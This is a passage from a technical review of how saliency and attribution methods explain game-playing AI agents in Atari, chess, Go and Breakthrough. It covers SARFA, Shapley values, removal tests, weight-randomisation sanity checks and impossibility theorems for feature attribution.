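All these comparisons relied on people looking at pictures, usually of one trained agent at a time. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) found that only 3 of 46 published claims based on such maps came with further experimental evidence. Beylier, Selder and colleagues designed their method partly in response to this finding, in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026).

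To summarize the saliency maps in a few numbers, the method adds up each map's values over all the pixels of each object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averages the totals over 50 screens. It uses the same screens throughout training, so any change in the numbers must come from changes in the network. The main maps use layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes an output score back through the layers and divides it among the inputs.

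Beylier and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four learning algorithms. Early in training, saliency shifted in all of them from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle, before their performance improved noticeably. The algorithms later diverged, and the bricks ended up with about 60 percent of the total saliency for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn a value for each action, but only about 20 percent for the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO.

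Changing the colour of the bricks tested whether this difference mattered. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their points, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above the bricks did not affect any of the agents. QR-DQN had reached about the same score as A2C and PPO in the normal game, so the score alone would not have shown its sensitivity to brick colour.

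This is much stronger evidence than a description of a few frames, because the maps led to a prediction that could have failed. Beylier and colleagues also found the heavy weight on bricks with three other methods, including plain gradients and a version of the blur method from 2018. They identified a likely cause in the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from, since agents with a larger store put more weight on the bricks. DQN agents with a smaller store also coped better with the new colours.

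These shares still need careful interpretation, because part of a share can reflect an object's size alone. In a version of Pong, doubling the size of the ball gave it a larger share even in untrained agents. The researcher also has to decide in advance what counts as an object, which is easier in chess because the input already separates the pieces.

The study doesn't separate the policy from the value, because Beylier and colleagues computed the profiles at a layer shared by the actor and the critic. The colour test concerns the policy, since an agent's score depends on its actions. Testing whether the critic also relies on the bricks would require recording how its value estimate changes when only the bricks' colour changes.

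## Checking the maps by removing pieces and by asking chess players

A reader who doubts how a saliency map colours a chess piece can remove the piece, run the network again and see how the output changes. Researchers have used such removals to make maps and to evaluate maps from other methods. They have also asked chess players which pieces matter, but that is a separate question from which pieces the network depends on.

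### A whole piece and a small nudge

Let x be the input for a position and x₋ᵢ the input for the same position without piece i, with the piece cleared from the history planes too. The effect of the piece on an output F is

Δᵢ = F(x) − F(x₋ᵢ).

The gradient's linear estimate of this difference can have the wrong size, as earlier examples showed, and it can also have the wrong sign. Suppose the output depends on one piece's entry x as follows:

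F = 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

With the piece on the board, x is 1 and F is 3 − 2 = 1. Without it, x is 0 and F is 0, so removing the piece lowers the output by 1. But the slope at x = 1 is 3 − 4 = −1, so a gradient map would colour the piece blue, as if removing it would raise the output.

Training does little to prevent this. Training positions contain only whole pieces, so the loss depends only on the output at inputs of 0 and 1. Adding c · x(1 − x) to a network's output changes nothing on any board, because the term is zero at both values. But it lowers the derivative by c for a piece that is present and raises it by c for one that is absent. Removal gives the same result for both versions of the network. This argument shows only that the two measures can disagree, and researchers have to measure how often they do in real networks.

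Removing pieces also takes little compute in chess. The position from the worked example has ten pieces besides the kings, so eleven forward passes would give a removal value for each of those ten.

### Impossible boards and pieces that work together

Some removals produce illegal positions. If a white knight shields its king from a black rook and Black is to move, removing the knight leaves White's king in check on Black's turn. A network will still return numbers for such a board, but it wasn't trained on positions like it. Kings can't be removed, and an empty square has nothing to remove, so removal maps leave both unrated. *Explaining a chess agents moves using local interpretable model agnostic explanations* avoids the problem with kings by moving pieces to other squares as well as removing them.

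A harder problem is that pieces often matter only in combination, like the two rooks that can each give mate, and removing one at a time can miss this. The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. Start with only the kings on the board, add the other n pieces back in a random order, and record how much the output changes when piece i arrives. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all orders:

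φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S)],

where S runs over all sets of pieces that don't include i.

*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) removes pieces from the board and applies SHAP to Stockfish 17.1's evaluations, converted to win probabilities. When the engine rejects a reduced board as illegal, the method gives the turn to the other side, and if that fails, it assigns a probability of 0.5. Changing the turn can distort the result, since having the move can be worth more than the missing piece.

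The calculation needs up to 2ⁿ boards for n pieces, or up to 1,024 for the ten pieces in the worked example. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, which take around five minutes.

Shapley values find the redundant rooks but, like integrated gradients, they don't show whether a win needs both of two pieces or only one. They also reflect many boards other than the current one. In one of Spinnato's examples, where Black is completely winning, a white pawn on f4 counts in Black's favour because, without it, White could give mate on several of the reduced boards. Spinnato warns that a piece's Shapley value is therefore not the change that removing it would cause.

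These values explain an evaluation. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) separates an input's contribution to the agent's behaviour from its contribution to the expected return, and the two can differ in a chess position.

### SARFA and the move Bb6

In *Explain Your Move* (2019), Puri, Verma and colleagues describe SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a removal method they designed to explain a chosen move. They presented it at a conference in 2020. Their main example is a position in which Stockfish, playing White, moves a bishop to b6. A white knight on a4 protects the bishop, which traps Black's rook on a5 and queen on c7.

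White's queen on d1 has no part in the tactic. Removing it makes Bb6 and every other move much worse, by about the same amount. The queen therefore matters a great deal to who will win but hardly at all to which move is best, so a map of the win estimate should highlight it, and a map explaining the choice of Bb6 should leave it blank.

Earlier removal methods don't make this distinction. Let Q(s, a) be the result the agent expects after move a in position s, let â be the chosen move, and let s′ be the position without the piece. Iyer and colleagues proposed in 2018 to score the piece by

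S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â),

which is large for the queen. The squared differences that Greydanus and colleagues used for Atari also respond to any change in the value or the policy, whichever move it concerns.

SARFA first measures specificity. It applies a softmax to the Q-values of the moves that are legal on both boards, which gives P(s, a), and takes the drop in the chosen move's share:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

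A change common to all moves cancels here, as it does in the gradient of a log-probability.

The second step measures relevance, meaning that the removal should leave the other moves in much the same relation to each other. SARFA applies another softmax to all moves except â, giving P_rem, and compares the two boards with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

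D = Σ P_rem(s′, a) · log[P_rem(s′, a) / P_rem(s, a)], summed over a ≠ â

K = 1 / (1 + D).

K is 1 if the other moves keep their relative shares, and it falls towards 0 as those shares change. The score is the harmonic mean of the two quantities,

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp),

which is low whenever either of them is low.

To illustrate the formulas, suppose Bb6 has a Q-value of 3, a quiet move has 2, and Bb4 (the bishop to b4) has 0. The numbers in this example are invented, but Puri and colleagues report that removing Black's pawn on c6 makes Bb4 better without affecting Bb6, so the table includes that pawn.

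| Piece removed | Effect on Q-values | Iyer-style score | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen, d1 | all fall by 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight, a4 | Bb6 falls by 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Black pawn, c6 | Bb4 rises by 4 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

Without the relevance step (K fixed at 1), the pawn would score 0.63. Puri and colleagues want its score to be low because Bb6 works equally well with or without the pawn. But the pawn also makes Bb4 a poor alternative, and a player who asks "why not Bb4?" would want to see it. SARFA is built to show which pieces the chosen move relies on, while a log-probability map, or a map of the difference between two moves' logits, keeps the pieces that make the alternatives worse.

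The relevance step also works unevenly, penalizing a piece much less if its removal raises the strongest rival move. If removing some piece raised the quiet move from 2 to 4, K would be 0.93 and the piece would score 0.60, even though it too affects only a rival. The quiet move already has most of the share among the alternatives, so raising it further changes the shares very little.

The softmax in SARFA depends on the unit of the Q-values, and with scores in hundredths of a pawn almost every probability would be close to 0 or 1. A piece whose presence counts against the chosen move has a negative Δp, for which a harmonic mean makes no sense. A gradient map can give that piece a negative colour. Removing the bishop makes Bb6 illegal, so SARFA's formulas give no score to the piece that moves. One of the published maps highlights the moving piece anyway, presumably because the code has a separate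 rule for it.

### What experts and puzzle solvers can confirm

For their first test, Puri and colleagues collected 100 puzzles with a single correct move and asked three players rated above 2200 to mark the pieces that matter for it. A piece counted as important if most of the players marked it. SARFA's scores matched these marks better than the Greydanus-style and Iyer-style scores did. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, which means a randomly chosen marked piece outscored a randomly chosen unmarked one 92 percent of the time. The harmonic mean of Δp and K also did better than either one alone or other ways of combining them.

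The figure stayed at 0.92 both when they removed a random piece the experts had left unmarked and when they removed one SARFA had rated unimportant. This shows that the agreement with experts is stable, but not that the maps identify the pieces the agent relied on.

The test doesn't measure faithfulness, the degree to which a map reflects what the program computes. The experts marked the pieces that matter in the position, which required no knowledge of Stockfish. A script that coloured every piece attacking or defending the destination square might agree with them fairly well without consulting the engine. Conversely, if a network found the right move for a crude reason, such as a bias towards checks, a faithful map would leave out pieces the experts had marked and score lower.

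The two checks probably give similar results for Stockfish on these puzzles. The engine calculates the lines that make the move work, so removing a piece the tactic needs should lower the move's score. Removing that piece might not have the same effect with a network such as Maia, which plays without search.

In the second test, forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve fifteen puzzles of average difficulty 1800. Each puzzle came either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods.

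| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus-style | Iyer-style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time | 77.53 s | 67.02 s | 70.95 s | 102.26 s |

The paper's text contradicts this table. It describes the Iyer-style maps as marginally better than no map, but players who saw them solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map and took about 25 seconds longer. According to the introduction, SARFA improved accuracy by nearly 25 percent and cut time by 31 percent compared with existing approaches, but neither figure follows from the table. Puri and colleagues implemented the Iyer-style maps themselves, so the poor result may not reflect the original method.

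If the 600 answers were spread evenly, each condition had about 150. The 16-point gap between SARFA and no map would then be unlikely to be due to chance, although answers from the same player aren't independent. The other maps lowered accuracy by even more than SARFA raised it. With Greydanus-style maps, players answered slightly faster than without a map but were wrong more often, which suggests that the colours made them confident about the wrong pieces. Puri and colleagues also observed that these maps confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic.

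The program computes each map from the correct move, so a good map acts as a hint. The study measures how much such hints help people find a move that the engine has already found. A map could help people find the move and still misrepresent how the engine found it.

Neither test included plain gradient maps. Puri and colleagues used Stockfish 10, which combines a heuristic evaluation with search, and they note that gradient methods don't apply to an engine that isn't fully differentiable. The results are therefore not evidence for or against a map like Poupart's, and evidence on gradients has to come from other games.

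### Gradient maps put to the test in Breakthrough

In Breakthrough, each player starts with two rows of identical pieces that move only forwards, and the first to get a piece across the board wins. Removing a piece causes fewer problems than in chess, because the game has no kings and the resulting position is usually still valid. *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (Pálsson, 2024) includes a study of Breakthrough, written with Björnsson, that first appeared as *Evaluating Interpretability Methods for DNNs in Game-Playing Agents* (2022).

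The study uses an AlphaZero-style network trained on 630,000 games of self-play on a board of five columns and six rows, and it covers only the value head. It compares seven ways of rating the pieces. Three are gradient times input, integrated gradients and Shapley values estimated from random orders. The other four are occlusion, which simply removes pieces; LIME, which removes random sets of pieces and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs; DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, which compares each unit's activity with a reference; and GradientShap, a variant of integrated gradients that samples its baselines.

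The main test used 10,000 positions. The network played each one out against itself, first unchanged and then without the piece that a method had ranked highest or lowest for the player to move. The table gives the percentage of games that this player won, for positions the network had rated even and for those it had rated nearly won.

| Method | Even, highest removed | Even, lowest removed | Nearly won, highest removed |
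|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 51 | 51 | 90 |
| Occlusion | 31 | 46 | 50 |
| LIME | 34 | 55 | 51 |
| DeepLIFT | 35 | 45 | 51 |
| GradientShap | 36 | 54 | 57 |
| Shapley values | 38 | 58 | 51 |
| Integrated gradients | 38 | 43 | 56 |
| Gradient times input | 49 | 52 | 66 |

In even positions, removing the piece that gradient times input ranked first lowered the player's win estimate by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 to 20 for the other methods. This gives little support for treating the brightest piece on a gradient-times-input map as the most important one. Saturation of the final tanh can't explain the result, because it doesn't change the order of the pieces.

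Occlusion has a built-in advantage here, because the method and the test both work by removing pieces. That advantage disappeared in a second test, in which Pálsson and Björnsson took positions where the player was slightly ahead and removed the lowest-ranked pieces one after another. The player kept winning for longest when LIME or Shapley values ranked the pieces, while occlusion and gradient times input did notably worse than the rest. Redundancy would explain the result for occlusion. If two defenders can cover for each other, removing either one alone changes little, so occlusion would rank both low and both would soon be removed.

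A third test, which didn't remove any pieces, measured how much importance each method gave to the piece that would cross the board four half-moves later. LIME and Shapley values again did best, and occlusion did worst. This test is weaker evidence about the network, since the value head may have based its estimate on something other than the piece that won the game.

All these tests measure a piece's importance in play. The games depend on the policy head and the search as well as the value head, so a piece can be vital to the result even if it barely affected the value estimate.

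### Policy and value maps in Go

The closest test of Poupart's two maps comes from Go. In *Visualization of Neural Network Inference in the Game of Go*, Mandai and Kaneko (2018) computed plain gradient maps of the policy and the value for a network that plays on a 9 by 9 board. They also tried SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of many slightly noisy copies of the input. They scored each point on the board by summing the absolute derivatives over all input planes. In 9,947 positions from 100 games, they then removed the stone at the highest-scoring point, including from the history planes, and measured how much the output changed.

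For the policy, removing the top-ranked stone changed the predicted moves clearly more than removing a random stone. The effect was strongest from the middle of the game onwards, and SmoothGrad did no better than the plain gradient. For the value, removing the top-ranked stone had more effect than removing a random one in the middle and late game, and SmoothGrad did better than the plain gradient.

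In the opening, the value result reversed. Removing a random stone, or even the lowest-ranked one, changed the estimate a lot, while acting on the top-ranked point barely changed it. Mandai and Kaneko suggest that random removals produce positions unlike any in the training data, for which the network's estimates vary widely. If so, the size of the change depends more on how unusual the resulting board is than on the importance of the stone.

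Some of the small changes may have another explanation, because their procedure left the board unchanged whenever the top-ranked point was empty. Most points are empty in the opening, and a sum of absolute derivatives can easily be largest at one of them. Ranking only occupied points would separate the two explanations.

They also extended the gradient to the evaluation after search. The search's evaluation of the current position is roughly the average of the network's values over the set T of positions it has visited, so its gradient is the average of the gradients at those positions. The formula is exact only if no captures occur along the way. Adding noise at the top-ranked point changed the searched evaluation more than adding it at a random point. The averaged gradient includes positions that a map of the root leaves out, but it treats T as fixed, although a real change to the board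 would also change which moves the search examines.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Policy Networks of Computer Go*, Pang and Ito (2021) studied a network that predicts the next move. They covered portions of the board to find which ones the prediction depends on, and used Grad-CAM to mark areas important for explaining a move. Covering measures how the output actually changes, which Grad-CAM doesn't, so agreement between the two would be stronger evidence than either alone. Covering several stones at once can also reveal stones that matter only as a group, although it doesn't show which of them are needed.

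*Visualization Methods for the Decision-Making Basis of Shogi AI Moves* (2024) rates relations between pieces instead. It identifies which attacks by pieces matter most to the policy and value outputs of dlshogi, a program that plays shogi (Japanese chess), and reports that the top-rated attacks significantly influenced both.

### Removal and attention in a newer chess model

Removing pieces can also expose what a map misses. In *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues (2026) trained image-generating models to mark the best move on a picture of a chessboard. In one experiment they removed or shifted one piece in each puzzle and used Stockfish to sort the results. When the original move was still clearly best, their model kept it 82.3 percent of the time. When another move had become clearly best, the model kept the original only 35.3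 percent of the time. The engine shows whether the change should have affected the move, which removal alone cannot show.

They then looked at puzzles in which an enemy piece can be won, using versions of their models trained on fewer puzzles. Removing that piece lowered the strength of the image model's chosen move by 0.67 on average, while removing another enemy piece lowered it by only 0.05. The large drop shows that the model's choice depended on the target, which is unsurprising because a capture has no purpose once the target is gone.

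The image model's attention maps, which show how much weight its internal layers give to each part of the picture, did not reveal this dependence. The target received slightly more attention than other enemy pieces (1.15 against 1.05 times the level expected by chance), but this difference existed before the model had learned any chess from the puzzles. In a second model, which generates a short video of the coming moves, the attention maps agreed with the removal test. Attention maps aren't gradient maps, so these results don't settle how a gradient map would have done, but they show that a map can pass a removal test on one model and fail it on another trained for the same game.

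## Tests and theorems on whether a map reflects the network

The weight-randomisation test replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and keeps the position the same, unlike a test that removes a piece. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned, because everything the network learned is in its trained weights.

### Replacing the trained weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran the test on image classifiers, including Inception v3, a large network for photographs. They randomised the output layer, then each layer below it in turn, drawing a new map after each step until no trained weights remained. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. Their measures for comparing maps included rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the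 orders are unrelated.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as random weights replaced the trained ones, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of layers had lost their training. The rank correlation of the absolute values also stayed high, but with the signs included it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the structure of the picture shows through whatever the gradient is. (One version of layer-wise relevance propagation is identical to gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias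 terms, so it shares the problem there.)

The effect would be even stronger in chess, where most squares are empty. Poupart's position has 12 pieces, so a gradient-times-input map of the current piece planes is zero on the other 52 squares for any set of weights. If squares are ranked by absolute value, two such maps with unrelated values on the occupied squares would have an average rank correlation of about 0.99. A randomisation test should therefore compare only the occupied squares, where the correlation between unrelated maps averages zero.

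Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps differed substantially between the two networks. Guided backpropagation still put positive values on most of a handwritten digit, although the network trained on shuffled labels had learned nothing general about digits.

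These tests are easy for plain gradients to pass. The gradient of a linear model is its weights, so new weights must give a new map. The tests also can't detect the opposite fault, a map that changes when the network's choices don't. This can happen to logit maps when every logit shifts by the same amount.

A network with two heads allows a more informative version of the randomisation test. If a programmer randomises only the value head, the win map should change and the move map should stay exactly the same; otherwise, there is a mistake in the code. Randomising only the policy head should change the move map and leave the win map exactly the same. Any likeness between the new and old move maps then comes from the shared trunk, and it shows how much of the original pattern did not depend on what the policy head had learned about this move.

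### The dispute over guided backpropagation

Adebayo and colleagues likened guided backpropagation to an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and needs no trained network. Rosynski and colleagues replied that the comparison doesn't seem to hold for game-playing agents. Their best evidence is a map of a Seaquest agent that had learned to stay at one depth and shoot whatever appeared there. The map clearly highlighted one fish but barely showed two others that the agent had learned to ignore. An edge detector would have outlined all three. They also saw stronger contrasts between positive and negative values in better-trained agents.

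These observations suggest that the maps contain more than edges, but none of the experiments randomised any weights, so they don't meet the test. An untrained network can also respond more strongly to one part of the screen than another, and a few frames can't rule out that explanation. The faults that Rosynski and colleagues found with guided backpropagation don't settle the question either, because a layer that passes nothing on gives a blank map whatever the other weights are.

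The closest they came to the test was comparing a Seaquest agent saved after 325 episodes with the same agent after more than 5,300. A new variant of Grad-CAM, which blocks negative gradients as guided backpropagation does, gave clear maps for the early agent and no visible highlights for the finished one. So this map does depend on the weights, although one would hope for highlights in the finished agent too. Rosynski and colleagues recommend using it to check whether a network is learning, up to five times sooner than the scores would show. But they didn't draw the map for an untrained network, so the early highlights could come from the network's architecture.

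*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a stronger case for guided backpropagation. It shows that the result of a randomisation test depends on the images used. If a photograph contains a single object, a map from almost any network tends to highlight it. The experiments therefore used inputs with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, with one network trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked clearly different from those of a random network.

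The failure in 2018 may therefore be due as much to the test images as to the method. Even so, guided backpropagation doesn't compute a true gradient, whether or not it passes a randomisation test.

### Five perturbation maps on four Atari games

Huber, Limmer and André (2022) applied the randomisation test to game-playing agents in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained a DQN agent on each of Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders, and compared five ways of making perturbation maps on 1,000 screens from each game: occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time; RISE, which averages the network's outputs over many random masks; LIME; SARFA; and the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues.

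Most of the maps changed as the layers lost their training. The main exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer became random. The method's formula helps to explain why. If a blur changes the last hidden layer by Δh, and W is the matrix of output weights, the method scores the blurred region by

½ ‖W Δh‖².

For a random W, this is on average proportional to ‖Δh‖². The map then mostly shows how much each blur changes the hidden layer, which stays much the same when the output weights change. When Huber and colleagues replaced the sum over all actions with the change in the chosen action's output, the maps depended far more on the output layer. Using black circles instead of blurred ones made little difference.

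(LIME's maps stayed similar on one of the three measures, but probably for a harmless reason. LIME divides the screen into the same segments whatever the weights are, and that measure responds to the edges of the segments.)

The other part of the benchmark tested whether the highlighted pixels affect the output. Huber and colleagues started with a fully covered screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 percent of the screen, beginning with those the map ranked highest. They chose this over deleting pixels because perturbation maps are made by deleting parts of the image. If the ranking is good, the output should rise early, so the area under the curve of output against pixels uncovered should be large.

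### The worth of the state and the worth of the action

A DQN agent has no separate policy and value heads, so each Q-value mixes the worth of the state and the action. Huber and colleagues warn that studies often ignore this, and they scored every map twice. One score used the Q-value of the chosen action, mainly to measure the worth of the state. The other subtracted the average Q-value of all actions from that Q-value to isolate the worth of the action.

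The table shows the average areas when black covered the hidden pixels. "Random" is a map of random numbers.

| Game | Q-value: occlusion | Q-value: SARFA | Q-value: random | Action: occlusion | Action: SARFA | Action: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3.08 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.23 | 1.70 | 0.06 |
| Breakout | 3.16 | 1.97 | 2.13 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite | 5.65 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 |
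| Space Invaders | 1.01 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.13 |

In every game, occlusion did better than SARFA on the Q-value but worse on the worth of the action. In Breakout, each did worse than a random map on its weaker measure. In Ms. Pac-Man, the other methods often highlighted the score display, but none of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at did. This fits those results, because the score helps to predict future points but a player doesn't need it to choose a direction.

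Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 settings in all and chose among them partly by this same kind of score, which gave the methods an advantage over an untuned map. They also divided each Q-value curve by the Q-value of the full screen, so every curve ends at 1. An average area of 5.65 therefore means the agent often gave partly covered screens a much higher Q-value than the complete one. These high values raise a map's score, even though such screens never occur in the game.

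The results also depended on what the test used to cover the pixels. In Ms. Pac-Man, occlusion with black patches scored 3.08 when the test used black. When the test used random noise, it scored 0.54, below the 0.85 of a random map. Occlusion with grey patches did the opposite, scoring 2.98 with noise and 0.32 with black. A map that hides pixels in the same way as the test still had an advantage after the change from deletion to insertion.

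Huber and colleagues tested no gradient maps, so their scores don't show how well gradient maps would perform. The difference between the two measures still applies to gradient maps, because it comes from the agent's output. The gradient of a Q-value is the gradient of the state's value plus the gradient of the action's advantage, and a map of the sum can't show which of the two made a pixel bright. AlphaZero-style networks have a separate value head, but a move's logit can still contain a part common to all moves, as the section on computing gradients explains.

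### A deletion test for each output

A deletion test of a move map in chess could start by fixing the chosen move *a* and its main rival *b*, then ranking the pieces by their values on the map. The kings and the pieces that make the two moves stay on the board so that both moves remain possible. Other removals can still make a move illegal, for instance by exposing a king, and the tester should skip those boards. The tester removes pieces one at a time without putting any back, starting with the highest-ranked, and also deletes their entries in the history planes. After each removal, the tester runs the network and records the margin z_a − z_b, which is unaffected by any change common to all the logits.

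The test of a win map uses the same boards but records the win probability. If the ranking is good, removing pieces in its order lowers the recorded number faster than removing them in random order.

Suppose the margin starts at 2.0 and the win probability at 0.80, and that removing three of the player's pieces has the following additive effects.

| Piece | Fall in margin | Fall in win probability |
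|---|---|---|
| Queen | 0 | 0.40 |
| Bishop | 1.5 | 0.10 |
| Pawn | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The next table gives the average of each output after one and two removals. Lower numbers are better. (After three removals, every order leads to the same board.)

| Order of removal | Average margin | Average win probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop, pawn, queen | 0.25 | 0.675 |
| Queen, bishop, pawn | 1.25 | 0.35 |
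| Average over all six orders | 1.00 | 0.525 |

The deletion order that starts with the bishop passes the test easily for the chosen move but does worse than chance for the win estimate. The order that starts with the queen does the opposite. A claim that a map has passed a deletion test therefore means little without specifying which output was tested.

Another useful test would be to try each map on the output the other map explains. If following the move map's ranking lowers the win probability as quickly as following the win map's, the win map adds no information about which pieces matter most to the win estimate.

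A failed test is harder to interpret than a pass because the map may be wrong, the removed pieces may be redundant, or the network may respond erratically to boards with several pieces removed, as Mandai and Kaneko suspected in Go.

### What the impossibility theorem covers

Tests like these can only show how a method performed on particular networks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general limit for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, whenever a network's output is the sum of two functions, the network's attributions are the sums of the two functions' attributions.

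The theorem concerns a user who wants to know how the network behaves near a given input, for example whether raising one feature a little would raise or lower the output. It assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the region the user is asking about, and that the network is flexible enough to behave differently inside that region while making up for it elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet the second assumption. Under these assumptions, any rule for inferring the answer from the attributions does no better than random guessing on some networks.

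The one-piece example from the section on removing pieces, here called F₂, shows why. Compare it with a simpler network, F₁, where x is again 1 if the piece is present and 0 if it is absent:

F₁ = x

F₂ = 3x − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.5).

Adding the piece raises both outputs from 0 to 1, so with a baseline of 0 any complete method must give the piece a value of 1 in both networks. But near x = 1, the first network's output rises with x and the second's falls. A reader therefore cannot tell from the value of 1 which network produced it.

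Plain gradients aren't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. In the example they are 1 and −1, which answers the question correctly, and the paper proves that the gradient succeeds in general if the changes are small enough. For F₂, that means less than half a piece, a change that can't happen on a chessboard. If the user asks about removing the whole piece, integrated gradients gives the right answer for both networks, but the plain gradient has the wrong sign for F₂.

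The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show that trained networks often behave like F₂. But in the paper's experiments on image classifiers, all the methods performed close to random guessing. The paper's practical advice is to define the question exactly, then consider answering it by running the model repeatedly on altered inputs.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

In *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek separate three things that an explanation of an agent might be about. Behaviour is the probability that the agent takes a certain action, the outcome is how well the agent actually does, and a prediction is an estimate of that outcome, made by the agent or by somebody else. For each, their method calculates Shapley values for what the agent observes.

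They illustrate the difference with a car that follows road signs. Each sign has an arrow and a distance. At the first junction the arrow points right, but the route to the left is just as short. At the second junction the arrow points left, and turning right takes the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for every turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination. It follows the arrow if it can see one and otherwise turns at random.

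At the first junction, the arrow raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1, so its value for behaviour is 0.5. Its value for the outcome is zero, because the car earns 8 points either way. At the second junction, the car earns 9 points if it can see the arrow. If it can't, it earns 9 or −1 with equal probability, an average of 4, so the arrow's value for the outcome is 5. The distance could help somebody predict the car's score, even though the car never uses it.

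In these terms, a move map is about the network's behaviour and a win map is about its prediction, but neither is about the game's outcome. To study the outcome in chess, one would hide a piece from the network for a single move, let it choose, and then play out the game with the piece visible again. If two moves win equally easily, hiding the piece could change which one the network plays without changing the result. In the Breakthrough experiments described earlier, Pálsson and Björnsson instead removed the piece from the game itself.

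The values also depend on how the method fills in what the agent can't see. Beechey and colleagues average the agent's action probabilities over the situations it meets that match the visible information. This avoids impossible inputs, but it can give credit to information the agent never uses. In their example with two junctions, a distance of 10 miles always appears with an arrow to the right. The distance is therefore enough to predict the action, so it gets the same credit for behaviour as the arrow.

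In chess, castling rights imply that a king and a rook are on their original squares, so a network that ignored the castling planes could still appear to rely on them. Beechey and colleagues also describe an alternative that fills in the hidden features independently of the visible ones. This alternative is more faithful in the sense used here because it gives no credit to unused inputs, but it can produce impossible boards.

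Exact Shapley values are as impractical to compute here as for a full chessboard, so *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for estimates that need less computation while keeping the three kinds of explanation separate. Approximation only reduces the computation. Shapley values are complete and linear by construction, so the impossibility theorem is a reason for caution here too.

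### Finding agents with a known right answer

All these tests are indirect, because nobody knows what the correct map of a trained agent looks like. For image classifiers, researchers can add an artificial feature to the training pictures that a network must use to get every label right, then check whether the maps find it. Huber and colleagues doubt this would transfer easily to agents. Reinforcement learning has no fixed set of pictures to alter, and it is unclear how an agent that plans for later rewards should respond to the added feature. The hint pixels that Greydanus and colleagues planted avoided both difficulties because those agents learned by copying an expert's moves.

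Comparisons with people don't show what the correct map is either. Beylier and colleagues cite 2021 work in which the perturbation maps of Atari agents gradually became more like where human players look, and agents with more human-like maps tended to play better. As with the chess experts' markings, this could be because both agents and people respond to what matters in the game. Beylier and colleagues' own test with recoloured bricks avoids this problem.

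*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) proposes testing explanation methods on the game console. An Atari console is complex, but its workings are fully known, and a differentiable version lets gradients pass through it. Researchers can then compare an attribution with what the machine computes, without planting a shortcut. A method that fails on the console would be hard to trust on an agent. Success on the console would be less conclusive, because engineers designed its logic, while a trained network may spread one computation over thousands of weights.

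## Changing the game or the network to test a stated reason

Anyone who reads a saliency map as an agent's reason is usually also predicting how the agent would behave in a slightly different game. For example, an agent that has learned to collect coins should take a different route when someone moves the coin. Researchers can test such predictions by changing the game. They can also change the network and see which abilities disappear.

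### Turning a reading into a prediction

Atrey and colleagues examined 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. The researchers who made these claims always took a bright region to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 of the claims they went on to explain the agent's behavior. Twenty-one of the claims were based on gradient maps, and nobody had tested any of those.

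Researchers tested two of the three claims by changing the game. In one case, they suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent kept to the route and did not eat the pellet. In the other, they turned the enemy formation in Space Invaders upside down, and the agent failed because it kept shooting from the left as before.

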